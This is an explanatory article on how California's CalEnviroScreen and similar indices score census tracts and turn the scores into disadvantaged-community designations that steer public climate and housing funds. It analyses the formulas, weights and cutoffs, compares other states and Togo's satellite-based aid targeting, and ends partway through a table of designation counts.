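# Algorithmic designation of disadvantaged communities and its effect on public funding

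## Why governments score neighbourhoods to decide who gets funds

Algorithmic designation of disadvantaged communities means scoring every small area in a state or country with a fixed formula and reserving public money for areas that score past a cutoff. American agencies use it to direct spending on pollution, climate, housing and transport. California has done this since 2014.

In San Francisco's Chinatown, thousands of low-income families and old people live in single rooms, often eight feet by ten, without proper ventilation, according to the Chinatown Community Development Center's *DAC Comments From CCDC* (2026). One Chinatown tract scored 74.52 on the 2026 version of California's index, according to the San Francisco Environment Department's *Proposed Amendments to CalEPA's 2026 Disadvantaged Communities Designation* (2026). The cutoff for being designated disadvantaged is 75. The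 list that the state proposed in July 2026 included no Chinatown tracts, and the final list in September kept the same categories and the same number of tracts. Bayview-Hunters Point, an old naval shipyard district in the same city, is on the list. Several of its tracts also scored below 75, but they keep the designation for now because they were above the cutoff in the previous version of the index. The Bayview Hunters Point/Southeast San Francisco AB 617 Community Steering Committee's *Public Comment on the Preliminary 2026 SB 535 Disadvantaged Communities Designation* (2026) thanked the state for letting those tracts keep it.

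Organisations that serve a neighbourhood listed as disadvantaged get priority for state grants, and low-income homeowners there can get free rooftop solar panels and discounts on their energy bills, as the San Francisco Public Press' *State Vulnerability Metric Overlooks San Francisco Neighborhoods* explains. An organisation in Chinatown, which isn't listed, can apply for some of the same grants without that priority and can't apply for others at all. Organisations in listed neighbourhoods still have to compete for grants.

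### The parts of the system

A census tract is a small statistical area drawn by the US Census Bureau, usually with a few thousand residents. For each tract, an agency collects measures called indicators, such as diesel pollution, asthma and unemployment. Because these have different units, the agency converts each one to a percentile rank, which is the percentage of tracts that a given tract equals or exceeds on that indicator. It then uses a fixed formula to combine the ranks into one score, called a composite index. The current version of California's index, CalEnviroScreen, has 23 indicators.

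A tract's status changes when its score reaches a cutoff. MTC/ABAG's *CalEnviroScreen Comparison Analysis*, from the Bay Area's regional planning agencies, puts California's cutoff at the 75th percentile of the overall score, so the top quarter of tracts qualify. Caltrans' *CalEnviroScreen 4.0 Instructions*, which the state transport department wrote for grant applicants, has them look up every tract in the project area and attach a screenshot of each. In the worked example, one project area contains a tract at 61 and another at 78, and only the second is above the cutoff.

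A high score has no legal force until it leads to a designation. In California, the Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) calculates the scores, and its parent, the California Environmental Protection Agency (CalEPA), decides which tracts to designate as disadvantaged communities. Designation can bring funding because the legislature has tied it to a set-aside, a minimum share of a fund that agencies must spend on a named group of places or people. According to OEHHA's *SB 535 Disadvantaged Communities*, 2,259 tracts qualified on their overall score in the 2026 designation. About 9.7 million people live in them.

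CalEnviroScreen is an algorithm in the plain sense, a published procedure that gives the same list whoever runs it on the same data. It needs only averages, one multiplication and a ranking, so a spreadsheet could do it. People, not a machine-learning model, chose the weights. Some of the inputs are estimates from pollution models, which can be more complex than the index itself. In *Encoding Justice with Data*, a review of the indices that American governments use, Daouda and Gould (2026) argue that such a tool does more than measure. Whoever decides what to count, and how heavily, largely decides which places are considered burdened.

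### Why a rule, and what it costs

Daouda and Gould attribute the preference for indices to agencies' limited staff, the spread of decisions across many offices, and the need to divide scarce money by criteria that agencies can apply the same way everywhere. A formula classifies the whole state in a single run, so officials don't have to choose deserving places one at a time, and 27 agencies can work from one list without each holding its own inquiry. California's legislature sped up the process further by exempting the designation from the state's ordinary rulemaking procedure, though it required at least one public workshop.

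A published formula can also make funding fairer, because a rejected place can check the calculation and officials have less room to favour friends. OEHHA insists on data that cover the whole state for a related reason. Several San Francisco agencies want it to use data from their own air monitors, which are more detailed, but using local data would give an advantage to places that can afford to collect them. Álvaro Alvarado, who supervises the tool, told the San Francisco Public Press that "the more affluent communities are going to have the most data".

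The score leaves out any problem that isn't measured statewide, even if it is obvious locally. CalEnviroScreen has no indicator for flooding or for indoor air, which is much of the problem in Chinatown's single rooms. The Canal, a largely Hispanic neighbourhood of 13,000 to 15,000 people in San Rafael, north of San Francisco, is not a disadvantaged community under California's rule. It sits at or below the level of the bay beside it, and in January 2026 the tide submerged cars in its streets.

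An official deciding case by case could have added the Canal neighbourhood to the list of disadvantaged communities. Under a rule, its supporters have to argue for a new category of place instead. In its *Public Comment on the 2026 Preliminary Designation of Disadvantaged Communities* (2026), Canal Alliance accepts that the state designates by category and asks for one covering tracts with both high climate hazard and high social vulnerability. Requiring this of claimants seems fair, since any other neighbourhood in the same position would also benefit. But it is slow, and it favours groups that can write to a state agency in the agency's own vocabulary.

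A rule also needs a cutoff, though the difference between a score of 74.52 and one of 75 reflects little about life in Chinatown. San Francisco's departments asked CalEPA to round scores to the nearest whole number, which would have qualified the Chinatown tract. But rounding only lowers the cutoff to 74.5, and some other tract will fall just below that.

### How California got its rule

The system began with Senate Bill 535, a climate law that California's legislature passed in 2012. The state caps greenhouse-gas emissions and auctions permits to polluters under a programme now called Cap-and-Invest, formerly cap-and-trade. The bill required that a minimum share of the proceeds benefit disadvantaged communities but did not define them. According to CalEPA's *Preliminary 2026 Designation of Disadvantaged Communities Pursuant to Senate Bill 535* (2026), the law told the agency to use "geographic,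 socioeconomic, public health, and environmental hazard criteria" and left the method to its discretion. The framework of CalEnviroScreen already existed when the law passed, and CalEPA says it chose the tool because its indicators most clearly match those criteria.

Few people outside the field paid attention to CalEnviroScreen until 2014, when the auctions supplied $872 million to divide. California Environmental Justice Alliance's *CalEnviroScreen debate signals new focus on environmental justice in state policy* reports that Bay Area agencies and legislators then pushed to throw the tool out, because the Bay Area had few tracts near the top of the ranking while Los Angeles and the Central Valley had many. A Central Valley assemblyman called this "a cash grab from the wealthiest areas of the state". On 31 October 2014 CalEPA announced that it would go ahead. It designated the top 25% of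 roughly 8,000 tracts, using the second version of the index, which had 19 indicators.

The formula moved the politics from individual grants to the definition of a disadvantaged community, where regions had to argue in public about a rule that would bind all of them. This is probably an improvement on lobbying for projects one by one, though a smaller one than talk of a neutral scientific method suggests. The Alliance had worked on the tool for five years and was not a neutral source, but it admitted that the first list missed places with long records of pollution. One of them was Bayview-Hunters Point, where campaigners won the label for some tracts only in the following years. Some of those tracts may not keep it for long.

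The list is now used well beyond climate funding. The SF CBO Coalition's *Draft CalEnviroScreen 5.0* (2026), a letter from 30 San Francisco Bay Area community organisations, calls it "the de facto state definition" of disadvantage because other laws and programmes have repeatedly adopted it. Daouda and Gould list government screening tools in nine other states. Those of Colorado, Michigan and Pennsylvania closely follow California's method, which multiplies a pollution score by a population vulnerability score. Maryland averages its components, and New York adds them.

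### Three families of tool

CalEnviroScreen and similar tools belong to the first family, an index cut at a percentile. Every tract gets one score, and the agency selects the highest-scoring quarter in California or fifth in Pennsylvania. This fixes the share of tracts that qualify in advance, which is convenient for a government with a limited fund. If every neighbourhood in California became half as polluted, the same share would still qualify, because the score is a ranking and not an absolute measure of harm. Relying on a single number is more awkward. Benjamin Huynh, a public health researcher at Johns Hopkins who has studied the tool, told CalMatters (2026) that composite indicators are "really just meant to be exploratory tools" and that nobody should base decisions on them. OEHHA replied that its model is transparent, fair and broadly applicable, and follows the recommendations of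 the National Academies. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, because a formula can be transparent and still rest on a debatable way of weighing bad air against bad housing.

A checklist of thresholds avoids that trade-off. The main example is the federal Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool, which the White House Council on Environmental Quality built for the Biden administration's Justice40 initiative. It has no overall score. A tract qualifies if it reaches the threshold on at least one environmental, climate or other burden and also on an associated socioeconomic one, usually low income. Meeting more than one burden threshold makes no difference. A tract completely surrounded by disadvantaged tracts can also qualify if it is at or above the 50th percentile for low income. The Bay Area's planning agencies use a checklist of eight demographic variables for their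 own funds. A tract qualifies if it passes the thresholds for both low income and people of colour, or for low income and any three of the other six. Rules like these don't fix the number of qualifying tracts, so the list can grow or shrink as conditions change.

The simplest rules set a cutoff on one or two variables. The New Markets Tax Credit, a federal tax break for people who invest in poor areas, is open to tracts where at least 20% of residents live in poverty, and to some others where family incomes are low. California has a similar rule alongside its index in Assembly Bill 1550 of 2016, which defines a low-income community as a tract where median household income is at or below 80% of the state's median, or below a limit that the state housing department sets. Anyone can check such a rule quickly, but it doesn't distinguish a poor tract beside a refinery from one beside a park.

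The Canal shows how much depends on whether a legislature picks an income test or an index. State figures in the Marin County Board of Supervisors' *Data Limitations in Draft CalEnviroScreen V5 Map Fail to Accurately Reflect Community* (2026) put its three tracts between the 89th and 94th percentiles for poverty, and two of them at 99.8 for low educational attainment. The Canal easily passes an income test but fails on the index. The state's Department of Water Resources counts it as disadvantaged on income alone, according to the City of San Rafael's *Public Comment on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 2026 regarding San Rafael Census Tracts* (2026). Both letters come from governments that want the money, but nobody disputes the poverty figures. The state paid nearly $1 million for climate planning in the Canal and a second Marin County community under a programme that accepts low-income areas, but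 the programme that would pay to build what they planned is open only to disadvantaged communities.

### Funding places and funding people

All three families are limited in that they label land, so a designation covers everyone inside the boundary, rich or poor, and nobody outside it. Under household targeting, a programme instead checks each applicant's income and ignores the address. Targeting by place makes sense for many of the things a climate fund buys, because no agency can clean the air on a street, plant trees or run a bus line for poor households alone. The case for targeting by tract is much weaker for bill discounts and solar panels, which can go to individual households.

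Place labels miss some poor households because they live in tracts that are comfortable on average. In San Francisco, luxury towers stand next to single-room-occupancy hotels, and the newcomers' incomes raise the tract's income figures. Shirley Jackson, who is 73 and has asthma, has rented a room south of Market Street for 15 years. Her tract qualified as disadvantaged in 2017. Its median household income has roughly doubled since, and it is no longer on the list, though Jackson told the San Francisco Public Press that conditions there had not improved. Averaging can also hide whole rural settlements. The California Environmental Justice Alliance's *Preliminary 2026 Designation of Disadvantaged Communities* (2026) points to poor unincorporated communities in the San Joaquin and Coachella valleys that are hidden within larger census areas, and asks the state to accept local income surveys,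 as its water board already does for grants.

Other households live in tracts that do badly on one measure but not on enough of them to be designated disadvantaged. Brightline Defense (2026), a San Francisco environmental justice group, counted 249 Bay Area tracts in the state's worst quarter for housing costs. Only 55 of those were disadvantaged communities by their overall score. The count covers tracts, not people, and an index of pollution and vulnerability was not designed to identify unaffordable rents. Still, the mismatch matters because agencies use the label to distribute housing money.

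California's law partly addresses the problem. Senate Bill 535 originally let a project outside a disadvantaged community count towards the target if it benefited one, and California Climate Investments' *Investment Targets Established by SB 535* reports that 16% of the $2.3 billion spent under those rules went to such projects. Assembly Bill 1550 ended this by requiring a project to be inside a disadvantaged community as well as benefit it. But it also created separate set-asides for low-income communities and households, and CalEPA's *Disadvantaged Communities (DAC) Designation 2026* (2026) counts every low-income household in the state among the "priority populations" for climate spending.

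That helps only where a programme uses the wider category. State utilities commission rules require San Francisco's public power supplier to offer one of its bill discounts by tract. In comments from the City and County of San Francisco (2026), the supplier's parent agency reported that ten of the city's 234 tracts accounted for almost a fifth of customers' overdue bills over two years. Many of those ten tracts are not designated as disadvantaged communities.

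## How a neighbourhood's score is calculated

CalEnviroScreen calculates a neighbourhood's score by multiplying two numbers, one for pollution and one for the vulnerability of the people living with it. Both numbers are averages of percentile ranks. *CalEnviroScreen 5.0* (August, Bangia and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure for the current version, which OEHHA released in July 2026, and includes a worked example for a real tract in Parlier, southeast of Fresno. In *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool*, Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the previous version, 4.0, from its documentation. Their copy reproduced every designation and matched the official scores to eight decimal places.

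### From raw data to ranks

Version 5.0 has 23 indicators in four components. Exposures and environmental effects make up the pollution half of the score, and sensitive populations and socioeconomic factors make up the population half. The table lists all 23 indicators, with percentile ranks for an invented tract beside a freeway and a rail yard.

| Component | Percentile ranks in the invented tract | Average |
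|---|---|---|
| Exposures | Ozone 40, fine particles (PM2.5) 75, children's lead risk from housing 80, diesel particles 90, drinking water contaminants 35, pesticide use 0, toxic releases from facilities 70, traffic 82 | 59.0 |
| Environmental effects | Cleanup sites 65, groundwater threats 50, hazardous waste generators and facilities 85, impaired waters 0, small air toxic sites 70, solid waste sites and facilities 30 | 50.0 |
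| Sensitive populations | Asthma 78, cardiovascular disease 66, diabetes 70, low birth weight 58 | 68.0 |
| Socioeconomic factors | Low educational attainment 72, housing burden 60, linguistic isolation 65, poverty 76, unemployment 57 | 66.0 |

Some of the raw figures behind these ranks are simple. Unemployment is the number of unemployed people divided by the civilian labour force, using Census Bureau survey data pooled from 2020 to 2024. The figure for fine particles is much less direct. OEHHA uses a grid of one-kilometre squares and combines readings from air monitors with estimates from a machine-learning model, which predicts ground-level pollution from satellite and weather data. If the centre of a tract is more than 10 kilometres from the nearest monitor, the whole figure comes from the model.

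OEHHA also removes days affected by wildfire smoke, because smoke affects different places each year and the agency wants a stable map of persistent pollution. That aim is reasonable, but it means that wildfire smoke doesn't raise a town's score even if it returns every summer. Washington State's index, which is modelled on California's, includes wildfire smoke as a separate measure.

All eight exposure indicators are proxies because, as August and colleagues acknowledge, no statewide data record what people breathe, drink or touch. The index instead uses pollution sources, releases and concentrations, and assumes that these correlate with human exposure. The ranks also don't account for how reliable each figure is. Earlier versions left out survey estimates with high margins of error, but version 5.0 dropped that rule because it was complicated and had little influence on scores.

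OEHHA next converts the raw figures for each indicator to percentile ranks. A tract with no hazardous waste facilities, for example, gets a zero for that indicator, and OEHHA leaves it out of the ranking, so tracts are ranked only against others that have the hazard. If a quarter of California's tracts have a hazard, the tract in the middle of that quarter gets a rank of 50, although it has more of the hazard than 87.5% of the state's tracts.

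A tract gets no rank on an indicator if it has no data for it, either because nobody collected any or because too few people live there. Its average then includes only the remaining indicators.

### One tract from start to finish

OEHHA averages the ranks within each component, which gives the right-hand column of the table, and combines the four averages as follows.

Pollution burden = (exposures + 0.5 × environmental effects) ÷ 1.5

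Population characteristics = (sensitive populations + socioeconomic factors) ÷ 2

Score = (10 × pollution burden ÷ 82.39) × (10 × population characteristics ÷ 96.71)

For the invented tract, the pollution burden score is (59.0 + 25.0) ÷ 1.5, or 56.0, and the population characteristics score is (68.0 + 66.0) ÷ 2, or 67.0. The highest scores of any tract in the state are 82.39 for pollution and 96.71 for population, and the last formula uses these to put both halves on a scale that ends at 10. The tract gets 6.80 for pollution and 6.93 for population, which multiply to 47.1 out of 100.

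The cutoff of 75 applies to a tract's percentile among all the scores, not to the score itself. Parlier's score of 60.41 is below 75 but ranks in the top 5%.

Whether an indicator is zero or missing can change a tract's score considerably. The invented tract has a zero for pesticides because nobody farms there. If the state had no pesticide data for it, the exposure average would cover seven indicators instead of eight and rise from 59.0 to 67.4. The final score would rise from 47.1 to 51.8, even though residents' conditions would be the same.

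Environmental effects get half weight because they measure whether pollutants are present in a community, not whether anyone comes into contact with them. For example, a contaminated lot behind a fence may harm nobody. August and colleagues still include such sites, partly because living near one can be stressful and damage a neighbourhood's reputation.

They also write that scaling both halves to 10 makes them contribute equally, but it's hard to see how it could. The formula reduces to pollution burden times population characteristics, divided by 79.68. Dividing by a constant changes every tract's score by the same proportion, so any other constant would give the same ranking and the same list of disadvantaged communities. Scaling would matter if OEHHA added the halves. Because it multiplies them, the half that varies more from tract to tract, relative to its size, has more influence on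 the ranking.

### What a rank leaves out

A percentile rank shows the order of the tracts but not the distances between them. Huynh and colleagues measured how much information about distance this loses in the version 4.0 data, using standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely values spread around their average. For the median indicator, the gap between the 60th and 80th percentiles was 0.6 standard deviations, while the gap between the 80th and 99th was 2.6. The second gap is more than four times as large as the first in the raw data, but the two are almost the same in ranks, at 19 and 20 points respectively.

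Pesticide use in Parlier is about 3,050 pounds per square mile, which ranks 95.15 out of 100. If use were ten times as heavy, the rank could rise by at most 4.85 points, and the tract's final score by less than half a point.

August and colleagues defend ranks as easy to explain and suitable for any indicator, however lopsided its distribution. They also argue that the distances between values are worth considering only if the raw data are accurate enough to support them, which they often aren't. OEHHA also wants to find places that are badly off in many ways at once. A method that kept the distances could move a tract up the list because of one or two extreme values, which the agency regards as contrary to the idea of cumulative burden.

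Huynh and colleagues think the z-score, a more common method, would probably suit the data better. A z-score is the number of standard deviations a value lies above or below the average, so a tract with extremely high pollution gets an extremely high score.

Whether ranks or raw values work better probably depends on the indicator. A concentration of fine particles is a physical quantity, and the state can check its model against monitors, so ranking neighbourhoods discards useful information about how much they differ. The cleanup indicator is a weighted count of contaminated sites, and a value of 8 need not mean twice the harm of a value of 4. OEHHA uses ranks for every indicator because it wants one consistent method, which is simpler but treats good data the same as bad.

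### Hidden weights

The only weight OEHHA assigns explicitly is the halving of environmental effects, but averaging the indicators within each component also weights them differently. Each of the eight exposure indicators makes up one-twelfth of the pollution half, and each of the six environmental effects one-eighteenth. In the population half, each sensitive-population indicator makes up one-eighth and each socioeconomic indicator one-tenth. A ten-point rise in a tract's asthma rank therefore raises its half of the score more than the same rise in ozone rank, only because asthma shares a component with three other indicators and ozone with seven.

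For the same reason, adding an indicator reduces the weight of the others in its component. Version 5.0 added diabetes to a component that previously had three indicators, which cut asthma's share of the population half of the score from a sixth to an eighth. August and colleagues say that the overall model did not change between versions, which is true of the formula but not of the weights.

Correlation between indicators has a larger effect. If several indicators in a component move together, a tract that is high on one will be high on most of them, so its average will be high too. If the indicators are unrelated, high and low ranks cancel and most tracts end up near the middle. *A multivariate analysis of CalEnviroScreen* (Greenfield, Rajan and McKone, 2017) reports the correlations in version 3.0, where 1 means that two indicators rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means no linear relationship.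 Low education and poverty had a correlation of 0.82. The paper's figures average about 0.56 across all pairs of the five socioeconomic indicators, but only about 0.15 across pairs of the seven exposure indicators that the tool then had. Pesticide use was negatively correlated with both diesel and traffic.

The standard deviation of an average of n indicators with equal spread and a mean correlation of r is the standard deviation of one indicator times √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n). A single percentile rank has a standard deviation of about 29 points. If the ranks are correlated about as strongly as the indicators Greenfield and colleagues studied, the socioeconomic average would have a standard deviation of about 23 points and the exposure average about 15. The socioeconomic component would then separate tracts more sharply and have more influence on their ranking.

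Greenfield and colleagues found that CalEnviroScreen's score was more strongly correlated with socioeconomic conditions than with environmental ones. They used principal component analysis, which finds the main pattern along which a set of variables varies. The score had a correlation of 0.82 with the main socioeconomic pattern and 0.59 with the main environmental one.

Huynh and colleagues approached the same issue by testing how well each indicator, by itself, predicted which tracts were designated. They measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen designated tract has a higher value on the indicator than a randomly chosen undesignated one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Education had an AUC of 0.91, so someone who knew only how many adults in each tract lacked schooling could have guessed most of the list. Pesticide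 use had an AUC of 0.52, and impaired waters, an indicator of pollutants in local water bodies, had 0.53. How strongly an indicator correlated with the others explained almost all of the variation in predictive power (R² = 0.96).

The pesticide indicator has little effect on rankings across California, but it can decide whether a farm town near the cutoff is designated as disadvantaged. Greenfield and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between pesticide use and the score, and concluded that the rankings would be insensitive to it. That holds statewide because most people live far from sprayed fields. In Parlier, however, replacing the pesticide value of 95.15 with zero would lower the score from 60.4 to about 52.

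Correlation between indicators is not always a fault. If poverty, poor schooling and limited English affect the same people, the index should give those people a high score. Double counting is a problem only if two indicators measure the same thing under different names. In *The Washington State Environmental Health Disparities Map*, Min, Gruen and colleagues (2019) describe building Washington's index and finding a correlation of 0.81 between linguistic isolation and race. They kept both, reasoning that someone who can't read a pollution warning in English has a different problem from someone who faces discrimination. Greenfield and colleagues judged that CalEnviroScreen suits its purpose, despite their doubts about pesticides. Its score had a correlation of 0.95 with the main pattern across all 20 indicators it then used.

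### Multiplying or adding

OEHHA could add the two halves of the score instead of multiplying them. The choice matters because the two methods can rank the same pair of tracts in opposite orders.

Huynh and colleagues give an example from version 4.0. One tract scores 9.2 for pollution and 4.3 for population characteristics, and another scores 6.5 and 6.1. Multiplying the two scores gives 39.56 for the first tract and 39.65 for the second, and only the second was above the cutoff. Adding them would rank the first tract higher, at 13.5 to 12.6.

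The second tract scores higher because, for a given sum, two numbers have a smaller product the further apart they are. If their sum is S and their difference is d, their product is (S² − d²) ÷ 4. The first tract has the larger sum, but its two scores are 4.9 apart, while the second tract's are only 0.4 apart. Multiplication also changes how much each extra point adds to the total. If the two scores were added, an extra point of either pollution or vulnerability would add one. When they are multiplied, an extra point of pollution would add only 4.3 in the first tract, where people already breathe some of the worst air in the state, while an extra point of vulnerability would add 9.2.

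August and colleagues give three reasons for multiplying. First, research has found that poverty and ill health make pollution more harmful. In one study they cite, the association between long-term exposure to particles and cardiovascular disease in older women was 50% stronger in poorer neighbourhoods. Second, risk assessors already use multipliers to allow for sensitive people, since a child may be ten times more sensitive than others to some chemicals. Third, emergency planners commonly rank threats by the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability", which produces a wider range of scores than addition does.

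The first two reasons are good, but they support a weaker interaction between pollution and vulnerability than the formula uses. The cardiovascular study's finding of a 50% stronger effect in poor areas is evidence of an interaction, which simple addition would leave out. But when the two scores are multiplied, a tract with a population score of 8 scores four times as high as an equally polluted tract with a population score of 2, a much larger difference than the study found. The ten-fold figure for children is large enough, but it applies to some chemicals and some people, not neighbourhood averages.

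The third reason matters little here. OEHHA converts the final scores to ranks, so their spread does not affect designation.

Multiplying percentile ranks also assumes that the ratios between them are meaningful, but August and colleagues warn that an area at the 30th percentile isn't necessarily three times more affected than one at the 10th. Averaging the ranks requires a weaker assumption, that a ten-point difference means about the same anywhere on the scale.

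Huynh and colleagues favour adding the two halves of the score, partly because the raw differences near the middle of the scale are so small that a moderate score on both halves may not mean much. A legislature might still prefer multiplying them if it wants the money to go to places that are both polluted and poor, since this keeps a rich suburb beside a freeway off the list. That is a judgement about who should get help, which evidence on health can inform but not settle. Huynh and colleagues found that plausible changes to ranking, aggregation and health measures could alter the status of 16.1% of tracts.

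### How other governments build their indices

New York's index has 45 indicators, CBS News reported. According to Daouda and Gould, it adds an environmental score to a population score. The environmental score averages pollution, land use associated with past discrimination or disinvestment, and climate risk, which is counted twice and so makes up half of that score. The population score averages income, race and ethnicity, health, and housing. California's CalEnviroScreen has 23 indicators, none of which measures climate risk or race. OEHHA says it will give climate priority when it considers changes for version 6.0 of the tool.

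When the two scores are added, a very high one can make up for a low one. This happened in New York, where the state set no minimum for poverty or pollution and some expensive neighbourhoods qualified, according to E&E News' *Wealthy N.Y. areas called ‘disadvantaged’ for climate aid*. On the Biden administration's federal list, which required a low or moderate income, only 0.3% of communities had a median household income above $100,000.

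But poor places can also miss out when a formula adds its component scores. Grist's *New York environmental justice leaders propose new definition for disadvantaged communities* describes a meeting during the drafting of the definition at which one participant was puzzled that some communities in the 90th percentile for social and health vulnerability were not on the map. Their totals were too low because they were far from pollution and climate hazards.

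Washington, like California, multiplies a pollution score by a population score, but it uses deciles. The latest version has 25 measures for 1,772 tracts (Doubleday, Flanagan and colleagues, *Washington Environmental Health Disparities Map*, 2026). For each measure, the state sorts tracts into ten groups of about 177 and numbers the groups from 1 to 10. It averages these numbers within four themes, multiplies the pollution half by the population half, and sorts the products into ten groups again. The Washington State Department of Health's *Environmental Health Disparities (EHD) Map Version 3.0 Updates* (2026) calls the release a draft that the department will keep revising.

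Deciles are coarser than percentiles. Tracts at the 71st and 79th percentiles both get an 8, and a tract at the 81st gets a 9. This avoids suggesting more precision than the data have, and Doubleday and colleagues add that it lets the state publish health information about small communities without revealing anything confidential. But a tiny change in the raw figure can move a tract near the edge of a group up or down a whole rank.

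Washington also classifies some hazards differently. It treats lead risk from housing as an environmental effect, while California treats it as an exposure. The original formula that Min and colleagues published for Washington gave environmental effects half weight because living near a hazard is uncertain evidence of exposure to it, which is much the same reason OEHHA gave. The same lead risk can therefore count for more in one state than in the other because of how officials classified it.

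The federal Environmental Justice Index covers the whole country. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR) built it to guide public health work. The index adds scores for environmental burden, social vulnerability and health vulnerability, then converts the total to a percentile rank. The first two scores use percentile ranks much as California does.

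The health part is cruder. ATSDR's *EJI Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that the health indicators show only whether a tract has a high estimated prevalence of a disease. The first version of the index covered five conditions, including asthma and diabetes, and added 0.2 to the health part for each one with high prevalence. A tract just above the cutoff for asthma got the same 0.2 as the tract with the highest asthma prevalence in the country, and a tract just below it got nothing for asthma. In effect, the score contains five cutoffs before anyone applies one to the total.

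The Environmental Justice Index includes race as a measure of the effects of racism. Where the law forbids the use of race, users can remove that indicator and rank the tracts again. McKenzie, Freelander and colleagues (2024) warn in *Technical Documentation for the 2024 Environmental Justice Index* that the index is not "a definitive tool for labeling 'EJ Communities'". California uses CalEnviroScreen for that kind of labelling, although it has a similar formula and much the same limitations.

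### Scores predicted from satellite images

These indices all depend on surveys, registers and monitors that cover all or nearly all tracts. Many poor countries have no such data. In 2020 Togo wanted to send emergency cash by mobile phone to poor people in the countryside, but it had no up-to-date register of them. Its Novissi programme, with money from the charity GiveDirectly, began by using a machine-learning model to choose places.

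Researchers had trained the model on household surveys to predict wealth from features of satellite images and other digital data. It could then estimate the wealth of small grid squares that no surveyor had visited. The programme averaged these estimates within each of Togo's 397 cantons, which are small districts, and chose the 100 poorest. Within those cantons, a second model used phone records to identify the people who were probably poorest.

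Emily Aiken and colleagues evaluated Togo's phone-based targeting in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). It wrongly left out 4% to 21% fewer poor people than the geographic options the government had considered, but 9% to 35% more than a complete register of households would have, which Togo lacked. For a government that needed to pay people within months, phone-based targeting was probably a good choice.

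In the later paper *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023), Aiken, Esther Rolf and Joshua Blumenstock tested such maps with survey data from ten countries. The maps seemed accurate partly because they could tell towns from countryside, which is easy. They were worse at separating richer from poorer places within rural areas, which is what Togo needed. Their errors also differed systematically between town and country, so a programme that covers both can send too much money to one of them.

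Models of this kind also tend to predict values too close to the average, so the poorest places look less poor than they are. This does little damage if a programme only ranks places, as Togo's did, but it can do a lot if officials compare the predictions with a fixed poverty line.

Such a map is also harder to dispute than an index. Someone in Parlier can look up the tract's 23 ranks, see which raise or lower the score, and dispute any of them. People in the canton ranked 101st in Togo could not have done this, because the prediction combined many image features that have no plain meaning by themselves.

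## How a score becomes a designation

CalEPA turns CalEnviroScreen scores into a list of disadvantaged communities by choosing a cutoff in the ranking and then adding some places that the ranking leaves out. Senate Bill 535 doesn't specify how many communities or what share of the population to designate, so the agency has chosen a cutoff for each list it has issued, in 2014, 2017, 2022 and 2026.

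### Where the 25% came from

CalEPA's *Approaches to Identifying Disadvantaged Communities* (2014), published in August for discussion at public workshops, described five possible methods. The state could rank tracts by their combined score, by pollution alone or by population characteristics alone. It could require a tract to pass the same cutoff on both pollution and population characteristics. Or it could rate tracts high, medium or low on each, and accept any that were high on one and at least medium on the other.

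CalEPA objected to using only one half of the score because the law's criteria cover both pollution and social conditions. The other alternatives to the combined score were stronger. Multiplying the halves lets a very high value on one make up for a mediocre value on the other, which a separate cutoff for each would prevent. The high-and-medium method would have covered 24.6% of the population, about as many people as the top quarter of combined scores, though not all the same people. CalEPA recommended the combined score for much the same reasons that OEHHA still gives for multiplying.

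CalEPA still had to choose a cutoff. It illustrated the top 15%, 20% and 25% of census tracts, and first proposed 20%. Earlier versions of the tool had focused on the top 10% of zip codes, where about a fifth of Californians lived, and the top 20% of tracts covered roughly the same share. After protests from the Bay Area, CalEPA widened the list to 25% but kept the index, according to *CalEPA Expands Definition of Disadvantaged Census Tracts* in CP&DR, a California planning newsletter. CalEPA (2014) described the new cutoff as a balance between "inclusiveness and concentration of funds".

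CalEPA set the cutoff at 25% because it wanted disadvantaged communities to get at least a proportionate share of the money. Senate Bill 535 reserved at least 25% of the fund for them, which is what a quarter of the population would get if the state spread the fund evenly. A longer list would have guaranteed its residents less than a proportionate share. CP&DR described the 25% cutoff less favourably, saying that most programmes guaranteed these communities no more than their proportional share.

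This is the best of CalEPA's arguments for 25%, because it is the only one that uses the number. But it only rules out higher figures, such as 35%. It allows 15%, 20% or 25%, and the only reason to choose 25% among these is to include as many places as possible. Agencies can also spend more than the guaranteed minimum. In 2014 the state's air board expected to spend at least a third of that year's money on projects for disadvantaged communities.

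### Do the 2026 figures support it?

In its July 2026 draft, CalEPA defended the same cutoff mainly with statistics on hardship. In 2023, 34.8% of Californians were poor or near poor, and 16.9% were poor by a stricter definition. Among people aged 25 and over, 15.3% had no high school diploma. About 21% of households spent more than half their income on housing, and 22% had trouble affording enough food.

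None of these figures is 25%. Their average is 22% and their median is 21%, so if they support any round-number cutoff, it is 20%. Someone could cite the first figure to justify a 35% cutoff, or the share of adults without a diploma to justify 15%. None of the figures measures pollution, which makes up half of the score.

The units also differ, since the figures count people and households while the cutoff counts tracts. If 22% of households are short of food, they might be concentrated in a fifth of the state's tracts, or they might be spread evenly across all of them, in which case no cutoff would pick them out. The statistics show that hardship is common in California, but to use them to justify a share of tracts, CalEPA would need to show how concentrated the hardship is. The agency claims only that the statistics give it "some instruction".

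CalEPA gives two other reasons. The first is that an overly broad list would spread the money too thinly to provide the needed benefits. This is a good reason for having a limit, but it supports 20% over 25% just as it supports 25% over 35%. To choose a percentage on this basis, the agency would need to estimate how much money a community must receive before the benefit is noticeable, and it doesn't offer an estimate. The second reason is policy continuity, which matters to people planning projects over several years. But continuity would have supported 20% equally well if CalEPA had kept its first proposal in 2014.

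The evidence doesn't show whether a cutoff of 25% is better than one of 20% or 30%. The 25% cutoff is a compromise that has lasted. In August, the Bay Area Legislative Caucus (2026) asked for the top 35% of tracts, but CalEPA kept the cutoff at 25%.

### Four ways onto the list

A tract can get onto the 2026 list without being in the top quarter. The table shows how many tracts qualified in each way in the last three designations. The 2017 counts come from CalEPA's *Preliminary Designation of Disadvantaged Communities Pursuant to Senate Bill 535* (2021). The 2022 counts come from *SB535 Disadvantaged Communities*, a map layer published by VTA, a Bay Area transport authority, and the 2026 counts come from OEHHA.

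| Reason for designation | 2017 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 25% of overall scores | 1,983 | 1,984 | 2,259 |
| Very high pollution, no overall score | 22 | 19 | 9 |
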